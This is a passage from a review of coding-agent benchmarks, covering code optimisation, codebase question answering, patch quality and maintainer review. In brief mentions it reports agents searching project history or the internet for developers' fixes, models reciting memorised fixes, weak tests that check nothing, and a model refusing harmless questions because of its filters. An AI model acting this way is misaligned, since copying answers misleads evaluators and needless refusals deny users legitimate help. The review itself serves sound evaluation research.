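| Added a cache | −0.054 | −0.017 |
| Ran work in parallel | +0.007 | +0.015 |
| Processed items in batches | +0.028 | +0.051 |

All seven combinations fell furthest behind the experts on tasks where the expert had moved work to lower-level code, for example by replacing a Python loop with one operation on a whole array. Agents also fell behind where the expert had added a cache, even though Ma and colleagues list caches among agents' typical shortcuts. All seven combinations beat the experts on tasks that called for parallel work or batching.

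The low-level result is large and agrees with the GSO findings. The wins are much less certain, because they are only a few hundredths and come from small groups of tasks. The data may also contain an error, because in one harness Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have identical results to three decimal places for six of the nine techniques.

Most combinations did comparatively better on individual functions than on modules, the larger units that make up a codebase. The experts' patches had the highest overall speedup but slowed some workloads considerably. Sehgal and colleagues interpret this as skill in weighing one workload against another, but the result would look the same if the experts had not noticed the slowdowns.

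### Fast but not numerically close enough

In some tasks, agents understand the design and still can't produce an acceptable patch. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* describes one such task from the first version of FrontierSWE. The agent had to speed up one layer, or stage of computation, in IBM's Granite language model. Human engineers had already optimised the model with specialised programs for graphics processors, so there were few easy gains left.

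Before timing a patch, the benchmark compared the patch's numerical results with a trusted version's on hidden inputs. A faster program can fail this check even if its formulas are right, because computers round numbers. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fast code for graphics processors often adds numbers in a different order, or does a multiplication and an addition in one step and rounds once instead of twice. Small differences can add up over many calculations.

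Most agents understood the layer and knew that it needed specialised code. But they had to speed up two phases, one that processes the whole prompt and one that produces new tokens one at a time. Many sped up the second phase but could not speed up the first, or could not keep the results close enough to those of the trusted version. Only two runs, one by Codex and one by Gemini, came near the speed of a hidden optimised version.

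The agents also mostly avoided the lowest-level programming. They could have written their own code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its graphics processors, but none of the final patches contained any. They generally used existing components and Triton, a Python-based alternative to CUDA. One Claude run experimented with individual processor instructions to control rounding. Prime Intellect does not say how many runs failed for each reason.

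### Who assigns the labels, and what counts as a mistake

Several of these percentages depend on a language model's judgement. For GSO, Shetty and colleagues read some of the logs, drew up a list of failure types and had o4-mini assign one to each run. o4-mini classified its own runs as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Its input also included the expert's patch and whether the agent had matched it, which could make any departure from the expert's approach look like the reason for a failure. It had to choose a single label at each step, even though an agent may well both look in the wrong place and stop early.

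*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Two models independently labelled a sample of failures, two of the researchers grouped the labels into broader themes, and a third model assigned the final labels. *InferenceBench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up the software that runs language models, uses fixed rules instead of a model to sort 180 runs by their logs and measurements. One category is for agents that get the standard settings to work and never try to improve on them. Fixed rules are easy to reapply, but they can detect only the problems the researchers thought to look for.

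The comparison with an expert patch has a different weakness, because the expert may not have found the best solution. In one GSO task, the expert reduced how often a program had to enlarge an array. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the final size in advance, so the program never had to enlarge it. In pandas task 50089, which turns a column into a dictionary, GPT-5 Mini converted all the values in one operation and also beat the expert.

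Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the causes of slowness themselves, so they know what each agent should have found. Artificial defects may be unlike real ones, so they mixed 12 of theirs with 12 real ones and asked reviewers to tell them apart. The reviewers were right 47.2% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. In a separate check, experts who saw only how the slowed applications behaved identified the added defect in 81.5% of cases, so some of these bottlenecks are hard for people to diagnose too.

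## Tests that ask models questions about a codebase

A patch that passes its tests is weak evidence that a model understands the codebase. The model may have guessed the fix from the few lines around the bug, or remembered it from its training data. Many bug reports also contain an error log or a file name that shows where the faulty code is. Several research groups therefore ask models to explain how a codebase works rather than change it.

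*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) suggests that a model can pass many SWE-bench Verified tasks with almost no view of the wider project. The researchers told the model where to edit and varied how much of the surrounding code it saw. On the 70 tasks that involve several files, the model fixed no more bugs when it saw an outline of the rest of each file than when it saw none of the rest. Seventy tasks may be too few to detect a small benefit, and finding the right place to edit may take more understanding than the edit itself.

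### A question about k6

Some questions require an agent to follow a call through several files, and others require it to explain a design or find the cause of a fault. SWE Atlas, a set of benchmarks from the data company Scale AI, includes examples of each. In one, the agent must give the exact sequence of connection attempts that the mail server maddy makes when a destination does not respond. In another, it must explain why the network tool Scapy matches replies from one gateway with probes that Scapy sent to a different gateway.

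A longer question is about k6, a tool that tests how a website performs under heavy traffic. A user reports odd timings from k6, suspects a bug in the measurement code, and asks whether to trust the numbers. The table lists five of the user's observations, each with the explanation that a correct answer must include.

| What the user sees | Explanation |
|---|---|
| After the first request, the times for connecting and setting up encryption are exactly 0 | k6 reuses the open connection, so there is nothing to set up |
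| The "blocked" time is sometimes 500 milliseconds and sometimes almost 0 | Some requests wait for a free connection |
| On a Windows machine, all timings are occasionally 0 | The system's timer is too coarse, so the start and end get the same timestamp |
| The steps that record a connection sometimes run more than once per request | The program tries two kinds of internet address at the same time |
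| A connection counts as new but took no time to set up | Go's standard library sometimes keeps a connection that one request abandoned and gives it to another |

None of the five is the bug the user suspects, so an agent that accepts the user's theory starts by investigating the wrong cause. The agent also has to look beyond k6's code, because some of the causes are in Windows and Go's standard library.

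### SWE Atlas Codebase QnA

The k6 question comes from Codebase QnA, the part of SWE Atlas that tests understanding. The other parts cover writing tests and restructuring code. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had professional software engineers write Codebase QnA's 124 questions on 11 open-source codebases. About 35% of the questions concern architecture, 30% the cause of puzzling behaviour, 23% what a new team member would need to know, 9% security, and 3% the use of a library.

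An agent can search, build and run the project, but must not change its code. For each question, experts wrote a rubric listing the separate facts that the answer must contain, about ten on average. Claude Opus 4.5 checks the answer against each item, and the answer passes only if it meets them all.

Scale has published two different top scores for spring 2026. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) puts the best scores in the low 40s, but also reports that the Claude Opus 4 series rose from about 17% to about 49% in eight months. The Opus figures come from a 30-question sample Scale used to compare Opus 4.1, from August 2025, with its successors up to Opus 4.7, from April 2026. On all 124 questions, Opus 4.7 scored 40.3%. The sample was apparently easier than the full set, so it is better evidence of a steep rise than of the level reached.

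Scores have since risen further, according to the live leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*.

| Model | Harness | Questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 40.8% |
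| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.3% |

Each score has a stated margin of error of about five points either way, so the order of the top four could be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats three attempts at the same question as three different questions. A low score also doesn't always mean poor understanding, because Scale counts refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 scored only 39.0%, partly because its security filters made it refuse some harmless questions.

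Some of the rise could come from contamination. The public dataset, Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA*, includes the experts' reference answers, so newer models may have trained on them. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for memorised solutions in the other two parts of SWE Atlas, but not in the QnA part.

### Running the code

Raghavendra and colleagues compared seven models in the same simple harness and found that higher-scoring models generally ran code more often. The best agents started the application, sent it live requests and watched what happened. Claude models more often explained the code without running it, which accounted for 46% of the rubric items they missed. GPT models ran experiments but left parts of the question unanswered.

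One question is why SimpleLogin, a service that hides users' email addresses, sometimes sends a reply to the wrong person. The cause is that two contacts can share a reply address, and the program uses the first one it finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the rubric's criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but tested only one reply, and met two thirds. GPT-5.4 set up a database with two such contacts, sent four replies, and recorded one going to another user. It still failed the question because it never tested a reply address that belonged to no contact.

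Running code is correlated with higher scores, but this does not prove that it improves understanding. Stronger models may be better at both running code and answering questions. Many of the questions also require evidence from running the code, so an agent that only reads it cannot pass them. A better test would give one model the same questions with and without permission to run the code, and grade only its explanations.

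### RepoProbe

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from GitHub Discussions, forums where users ask a project's developers for help. These questions usually do not name a file or include an error log. The researchers collected 5,233 answered discussions from projects created since 2024 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 filter and rewrite them. Human experts then rejected more than half of the remaining 1,107 questions, mostly because the questions could be answered without the codebase. The final 500 questions cover 50 codebases, which average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code.

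RepoProbe scores each answer out of ten, with nine points for up to four facts from the answer accepted in the forum and one for clarity. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 62.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest share of perfect answers, 27.5%. These averages are not comparable with the SWE Atlas scores because RepoProbe gives partial credit. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2, so newer models were not always better. GPT-5.2 earned 84.7% of the points for clarity but only 60.3% of those for facts, so a reader cannot judge an answer by how well it is written.

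The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash sort the weak answers of three leading models by type of failure. On average, the model found the right code but misread it in 33% of these answers, gave a vague or incomplete answer in 28%, and never found the relevant files in 19%. Another 16% proposed a code change when they should have explained the existing design, and 4% referred to things that did not exist. If these labels are right, the models misread code more often than they failed to find it. However, the researchers checked by hand only the answers labeled as proposing a code change.

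In the main example of that fourth group, a user of adk-python, a toolkit for building agents, asks for a setting to change where the program saves its logs, because it crashes on Windows while creating a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. GPT-5.2 wrote a plan for adding the setting, but the program would still have crashed, because Windows requires special permission to create such links. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it. This is also a code change, so the model's mistake was misdiagnosing the problem, not proposing an edit.

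### Answers from memory

In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) investigated how much models rely on memorised text to answer such questions. They matched 1,318 questions from Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers, with 134 Java projects. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 482 of the questions. The two models also graded the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the answers the askers had accepted.

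The models first answered without seeing any of the project's code. The researchers compared questions people posted before and after each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. In a second test, software searched the project and gave the models relevant code.

| | Posted before the cutoff | Posted after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no project code | 6.97 | 5.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no project code | 6.59 | 5.44 |
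| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with project code | 7.00 | 5.68 |

Alebachew and colleagues conclude that much of the models' success comes from memory. Some answers matched accepted ones almost word for word, though the researchers give only examples, not a count. One example is the advice to replace Java's int type with Integer, which a model could easily phrase the same way without having seen the original.

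The drop of about one point is consistent with memorisation, but the newer questions may also be harder or concern software versions that the models had never seen. The models kept most of their score on questions from after the cutoff, so they were not just repeating memorised answers. These scores don't show that the models understood the projects, since they had not seen the code. General knowledge of Java and popular libraries was evidently enough for many questions. Adding the project's code raised Claude's score on the newer questions by only 0.24 points, so models from 2024 gained little from the code, at least with this search method.

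RepoProbe reduces the problem by using recent projects and rejecting questions that can be answered without the codebase. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) separates its 528 questions about code from 100 that depend on documentation, which a model may have memorised.

### Changing the names

Another way to test whether a model reads code or relies on familiar patterns is to rename things. A program normally behaves the same if a programmer consistently replaces the names of its functions and variables. The following function, for example, has a misleading name:

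```python
def compute_max(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result = result + v
    return result
```

For the list [2, 5, 3], the function returns the sum, 10. A model that predicts 5, the largest number, has relied on the function's name instead of its code.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced names in two collections of programs. Four models' scores for summarising ordinary classes (units of code that group related functions) fell by 11 to 29 points. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game under its original names, but only described the code line by line after the names were replaced. Scores changed by less than six points on solutions to programming-contest problems, where most names are a letter or two.

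A model can follow the code and still write a worse summary without the original names, because names carry information about a program's purpose that the remaining code may not contain. A human reader might not recognise Minesweeper either. Predicting a program's output is a better test, because the code and the input determine the answer. With the names replaced, correct predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1% for the ordinary classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% for the contest programs. Le, Pham and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models recall memorised programs. The new names may also make the code harder to keep track of, especially where they look alike. But a model that relied entirely on the original names could not have predicted 71% of the contest programs' outputs without them.

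Researchers can draw a more specific conclusion from tests with misleading names, because they can check whether the wrong answers match what the names suggest. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions names taken from unrelated code and found that models' answers often shifted towards what those names suggested. Changing the prompt or training the models further did not remove the effect, but it was smaller when nearby code was enough to determine the answer. The models they tested, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old. Shen and colleagues also point out that misleading names confuse human programmers.

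Reasoning models from 2025 had the same weakness. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), models had to work out what kinds of data a function accepts and returns. The best results after renaming came from OpenAI's o3, which kept about 64% of its original score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept about 62%.

There is less evidence for newer models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it rewrote deliberately unreadable code. These names could mislead the next reader, but a model may keep a name without treating it as accurate, so the result is weaker evidence about the model's understanding than a wrong prediction would be.

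### Varying the amount of code

Models can also fail because they have too much code to read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises LongCodeU, a 2025 test of nine models whose context windows held between 128,000 and a million tokens. Their performance fell substantially when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and they did worst on questions about how parts of the code relate to each other.

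Smaller increases in the amount of code provided have mixed effects. *RepoReasoner* (2026) had models predict a program's output from either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code retrieved by a search. With the larger amount, Qwen-2.5-14B's score rose from 36.0% to 40.3%, while the score of Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, a version with extra training on code, fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. The larger selection is more likely to include the code a model needs, but it also includes more irrelevant code.

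To measure the effect of context length alone, researchers have to keep the question and the relevant code fixed, add only unrelated code, and run the test several times at each length. *AOCI* (2026) cites studies in which performance fell even though all the relevant evidence was in the context window. Such a drop shows that the model could not use the evidence reliably among so much other text, but it might still understand the same code on its own. An agent can avoid part of the problem by opening only the files it needs.

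*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* found that plain-language summaries were a poor substitute for the code to be edited, since they were enough to answer only 4 of 45 questions about its behaviour.

### Grading the answers

These benchmarks use a model to grade explanations, because a test suite cannot. Asking the model for one overall grade gives unstable results. Yang and colleagues found an answer that received 50% in one run and 90% in another, because the grading model treated the same statement first as an error and then as a useful addition. Grading with a checklist instead reduced the standard deviation of Claude Opus 4.5's score over five runs from 3.5 points to 1.5, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 3.3 to 2.4.

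Judges are more consistent when they grade single facts. When Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 510 rubric items five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. It also agreed closely with human graders on a separate sample of 200. But when every item must pass, even a low error rate can fail many correct answers. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct items, a perfect answer to a question with 11 items would fail about 20% of the time.

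Longer answers tend to score higher on SWE Atlas, perhaps because they are more likely to mention every item in the rubric. A rubric can discourage models from listing everything they can think of by including false statements that an answer must avoid, as the rubrics in SWE Atlas and *RepoEviAgent* (2026) do.

When an answer leaves out a fact, the agent may not have known it or may not have thought it worth mentioning. In one SWE Atlas question, a user of Grafana, a monitoring tool, asks how its alerts behave under stress. The user wants to know what the system works on first, what happens to cancelled checks, and whether results ever arrive out of order. One of the 11 rubric items requires the answer to describe how Grafana retries a failed check, which the user never asks about. An agent could understand the retries but leave them out, and fail the whole question. A follow-up question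 would show whether the agent understood them, but SWE Atlas gives each agent only one turn.

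## Tests that ask agents to change a codebase

An agent that can explain how a codebase works may still break it when it makes a change. The best-known test of agents' code changes is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, where a user reported that the function nthroot_mod sometimes misses a correct answer. For example, it should find every x for which x⁵ leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Because 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 is an answer, but the function did not return it.

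The agent gets the user's report and SymPy's code as it stood before the developers fixed the bug. After the agent edits the code, the graders run hidden tests, all of which the patch must pass. Some of these tests failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means that the agent broke something. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch guards against cheating in its own runs by giving the agent no network access and deleting the part of the project's history that contains the developers' fix.

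Vals AI tested nearly every model on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in the same simple harness. The table gives five of the results, with tasks grouped in columns by how long they would take an experienced engineer.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
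| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |

Opus 5 ranked first on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

### Flawed tests and memorised fixes

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. For OpenAI's audit, experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including the SymPy task. Its hidden tests cover all three bugs that the developers' pull request fixed, but its description mentions only one. In another task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses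 a different name fails.

OpenAI judged these 82 flawed tasks to be extremely hard or impossible for anyone. Yet Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered some of the fixes. One Django task has tests that require a parameter named edit_only that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix for a different Django task when given only the task's number. OpenAI may also have overestimated the effect of the flaws, since a strong agent can guess some unstated requirements from the surrounding code.

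Even if memorization did not help the model, a score of 97% would mostly be evidence of skill at small repairs. Only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the tasks require changes to only one file. These tasks do not test work on private code, changes that affect dozens of files, or the quality of the tests an agent writes. They also do not show whether a maintainer would accept the patch or how easily someone could build on it later.

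### Private code and larger changes

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 tasks whose solutions change an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files. The 731 public tasks use code under licences that make AI companies less likely to train on it. Another 858 tasks are held back, and the remaining 276 come from the private commercial code of 18 start-ups.

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale AI concludes that unseen private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. The models may have done better on the public tasks because they had seen them in training, but the commercial tasks may also be harder. There are only 276 commercial tasks, so the drop for Opus 4.1 could also be due to chance, though the drop for GPT-5 is probably too large for that.

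Scores on the public tasks have since risen steeply. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3% at its launch, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to interpret because of the broken tasks mentioned in the first section, which led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark. The flaws can lower or raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, OpenAI's human reviewers complained mainly that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

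Scores also depend on the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested GPT-5.4 in two harnesses. The model scored 50.5% with a plain terminal and 54.7% in Codex, while the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. CAIS also found that in some runs, agents searched the project's history or the internet for the developers' fix. It blocked both in its own version of the benchmark, but scores from setups that allow either may include copied solutions.

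SWE-Bench ProMax tests larger changes. Its 170 tasks, in seven programming languages, are refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does. Shi and colleagues started from 29,782 code changes made since January 2025. Experts rewrote the task descriptions and removed tests that were too strict or that checked unstated requirements. The average solution changes 262 lines in 11.5 files, not counting tests. A few huge tasks raise the average number of files, since only 30% of the tasks involve more than ten. In the largest task, the developers of F Prime, NASA's flight software, edited 244 files to replace an old header file with a new one throughout the codebase.

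| Model | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Solved in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% |

With 170 tasks, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the order of the top four models in OpenHands is uncertain. Changing the harness affects GPT-5.2's score by much more than that. Shi and colleagues published these results in August 2026, but they tested older models, so current ones would probably score higher.

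The researchers think that agents failed mainly because their changes were incomplete. About 90% of the developers' solutions changed 20 files or fewer, whereas 90% of the patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed about ten or fewer. Agents often edited the central files correctly but did not update other code that calls them, configuration files or test data. File counts are indirect evidence, because a good solution can change fewer files than the developers' did. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones. In failed runs, agents kept reading files, making edits and undoing them, without extending the change to more of the codebase.

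### Refactoring and test writing in SWE Atlas

Scale AI found the same incomplete work in SWE Atlas, whose question tests the previous section covered. The refactoring part includes tasks such as splitting up a large component or moving shared code into its own module. According to Siegel, the best agents completed just under half of these tasks in May 2026. Most models kept the existing tests passing, but they missed places that needed the same change, left behind code that was no longer used, or broke unusual cases while simplifying the main one. Success depended strongly on whether the agent had edited every file that needed it.

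The test-writing part gives an agent a codebase that lacks tests for some important behaviour. The best scores were in the mid-40s. The most common problem was a test that runs the right code but checks almost nothing, as in this example:

```python
# Weak: passes for any result
price = apply_discount(100, 0.2)
assert price is not None

# Strong: passes only for the right result
price = apply_discount(100, 0.2)
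assert price == 80
```

If a bug adds the discount instead of subtracting it, the function returns 120 and the weak test still passes. Graders can detect such tests by deliberately putting bugs into the code and checking whether any test fails. Agents that wrote more tests tended to do worse on this check. Among models run in the same harness, the leading one wrote the fewest tests.

Agents were also inconsistent. Across SWE Atlas, models were two to three times as likely to solve a task at least once in three attempts as to solve it all three times. Scores on the question tests have risen by about 20 points since May, so the best scores for refactoring and test writing have probably risen too.

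### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Maintainers look at more than test results when they decide whether to merge a pull request. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much difference this makes on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hidden tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written a patch. They could accept it or request changes, and METR counted requests for changes as rejections.

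Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of the tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 34% / 0.68, or 50%, and the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 36 points to 20.

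The actual gap averaged 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

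The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. METR expects that better prompts and feedback would fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers didn't count missing tests against the agents. The results also predate the models that score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified, so they don't show whether the gap has closed.

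In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at the coding company Cognition present a benchmark that scores patches by maintainers' standards. They had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed the requirements for every task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the points.

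The graders run hidden tests and check that the patch changes only what it needs to. They also check that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, since a test that passes there cannot detect the problem the agent had to solve. A language model judges readability and style.

One task, in C++, asks the agent to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled warnings of several lines in a way that the maintainer had ruled out:

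```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but if the developers later change LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the second line of Opus's warning will still go to the screen. The maintainer marked this requirement as a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero, even though a reviewer could get it fixed with one comment. A low FrontierCode score therefore does not mean that most of an agent's patches are useless.

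In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Claude Fable 5 later scored 29.3% on the hardest 50, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that in the next version, agents that looked up a solution online scored zero. Cognition has since released FrontierCode 2.0. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. Because the benchmark changed between versions, the rise from the June scores does not reliably measure progress.

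### Where failed patches go wrong

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, read each failed attempt to find its first serious mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each tried 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed.

| First serious mistake | Failed attempts | Share |
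|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix, poor strategy or hard-coded value | 90 | 37% |
| Misread request or missing background knowledge | 71 | 29% |
| None: the tests rejected a reasonable patch | 40 | 16% |
| Damage to other code, or code that runs at the wrong time | 21 | 9% |
| Missed some of the places that had to change | 17 | 7% |
| Unnoticed failure of an editing command | 4 | 2% |

The shares are rough because a few hard tasks account for most of the failures. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed 24 tasks on all three attempts, and those attempts make up 72 of its 82 failures.

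In 71 attempts, the agent misread the request. In 27 of these, it followed a misleading hint in the bug report or an old note in the code. For example, one scikit-learn function has to start a curve at a threshold above every possible score. The user who reported the bug suggested limiting the threshold to 1, and Gemini built its patch around that idea. The developers used infinity instead. In the other 44 attempts, the agent misunderstood the task or did not know a rule that the report relied on without stating, such as a detail of a web standard.

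Incomplete fixes were the largest category. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude added an option to write tables with extra header rows but did not update the code that reads tables, so the library crashed when reading its own output. In another, Claude had to stop the library from converting low-precision decimal numbers to a higher precision. Its new rule converted everything except decimal and complex numbers, so it also turned true-or-false values into decimals. The developers' rule converted only whole numbers. Jiang and colleagues count this second case as damage to other code.

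**Wrong locations and missed call sites.** Agents rarely failed to find the main place to edit. Most of the 17 failures in this group were incomplete changes. One task required a new parameter in all of Django's database constraints, which are rules about what data a table may contain. The models updated the main module but missed a constraint for PostgreSQL in another folder. Missed files were a much bigger problem on ProMax, probably because most SWE-bench tasks need a change to only one file. As an earlier section described, agents that optimise code also have more trouble finding the right place to edit, perhaps because a bug report usually gives better clues than a slow program does.

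**Misused and invented interfaces.** One Django task involved a setting for where files are stored. Claude's code created the storage object only when the program first used it, but Django needs the object to exist from the start, so the program crashed. This mistake belongs to the group of 21. Jiang and colleagues have no category for calls to functions that do not exist. These calls usually cause an error as soon as the agent runs the code, so agents probably fix most of them before submitting a patch.

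GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from the Docutils library to add one event to the documentation tool Sphinx. Sphinx's developers wrapped an existing function instead. Later fixes to the copied lines in Docutils would not have reached Sphinx. Jiang and colleagues classify the copying as a poor strategy and do not count duplication separately.

The tests rejected 40 patches that the researchers considered reasonable. In one Django task, Claude stored the maximum length of a text field as a string instead of a number. The web page is identical either way, but the test checks the type. When the researchers added a warning about this to the prompt, Gemini went from failing the task every time to passing it every time.

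Other estimates of this problem vary widely. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. OpenAI found flaws in more than half of the tasks it audited. These figures measure different things, since a patch can contain a real mistake even when the test is unfair. METR's sample is small enough that the true rate could be several times higher.

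Jiang and colleagues tested 2025 models and looked only at patches that failed. The table therefore omits mistakes that the hidden tests did not catch, including many that a maintainer would notice.

### Agents that build on their own code

Most of these benchmarks use codebases that human developers designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well an agent extends a program that it designed itself. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total.

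In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. At the first checkpoint, the tool searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it later. The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session with its old code but no record of the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

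Orlanski and colleagues report three scores. The core score is the share of checkpoints at which the new features work in the ordinary cases the request describes. The isolated score also requires the program to pass hidden tests of less obvious cases and error handling. The strict score further requires it to pass all tests from earlier checkpoints. The table shows newer results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same benchmark.

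| Model and reasoning effort | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% |

Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at 145 of the 196 checkpoints but met the strict standard at only 28. Most of this gap comes from incomplete new work. At 87 of the 117 checkpoints in the gap, the program failed on less obvious cases or error handling in the new features. At the other 30, it failed only tests from earlier checkpoints. Some of those failures may be old mistakes that the agent never repaired, since it is not told which tests it failed, so damage to old features accounts for at most about a quarter of the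 gap.

The strict score also falls quickly because a single failure fails the whole checkpoint, as with the rubrics in SWE Atlas. Programs with a strict score of 16% can therefore still do most of what users asked for, but users can rarely rely on them without checking them. None of the 15 models in the original study completed any problem without failing a test.

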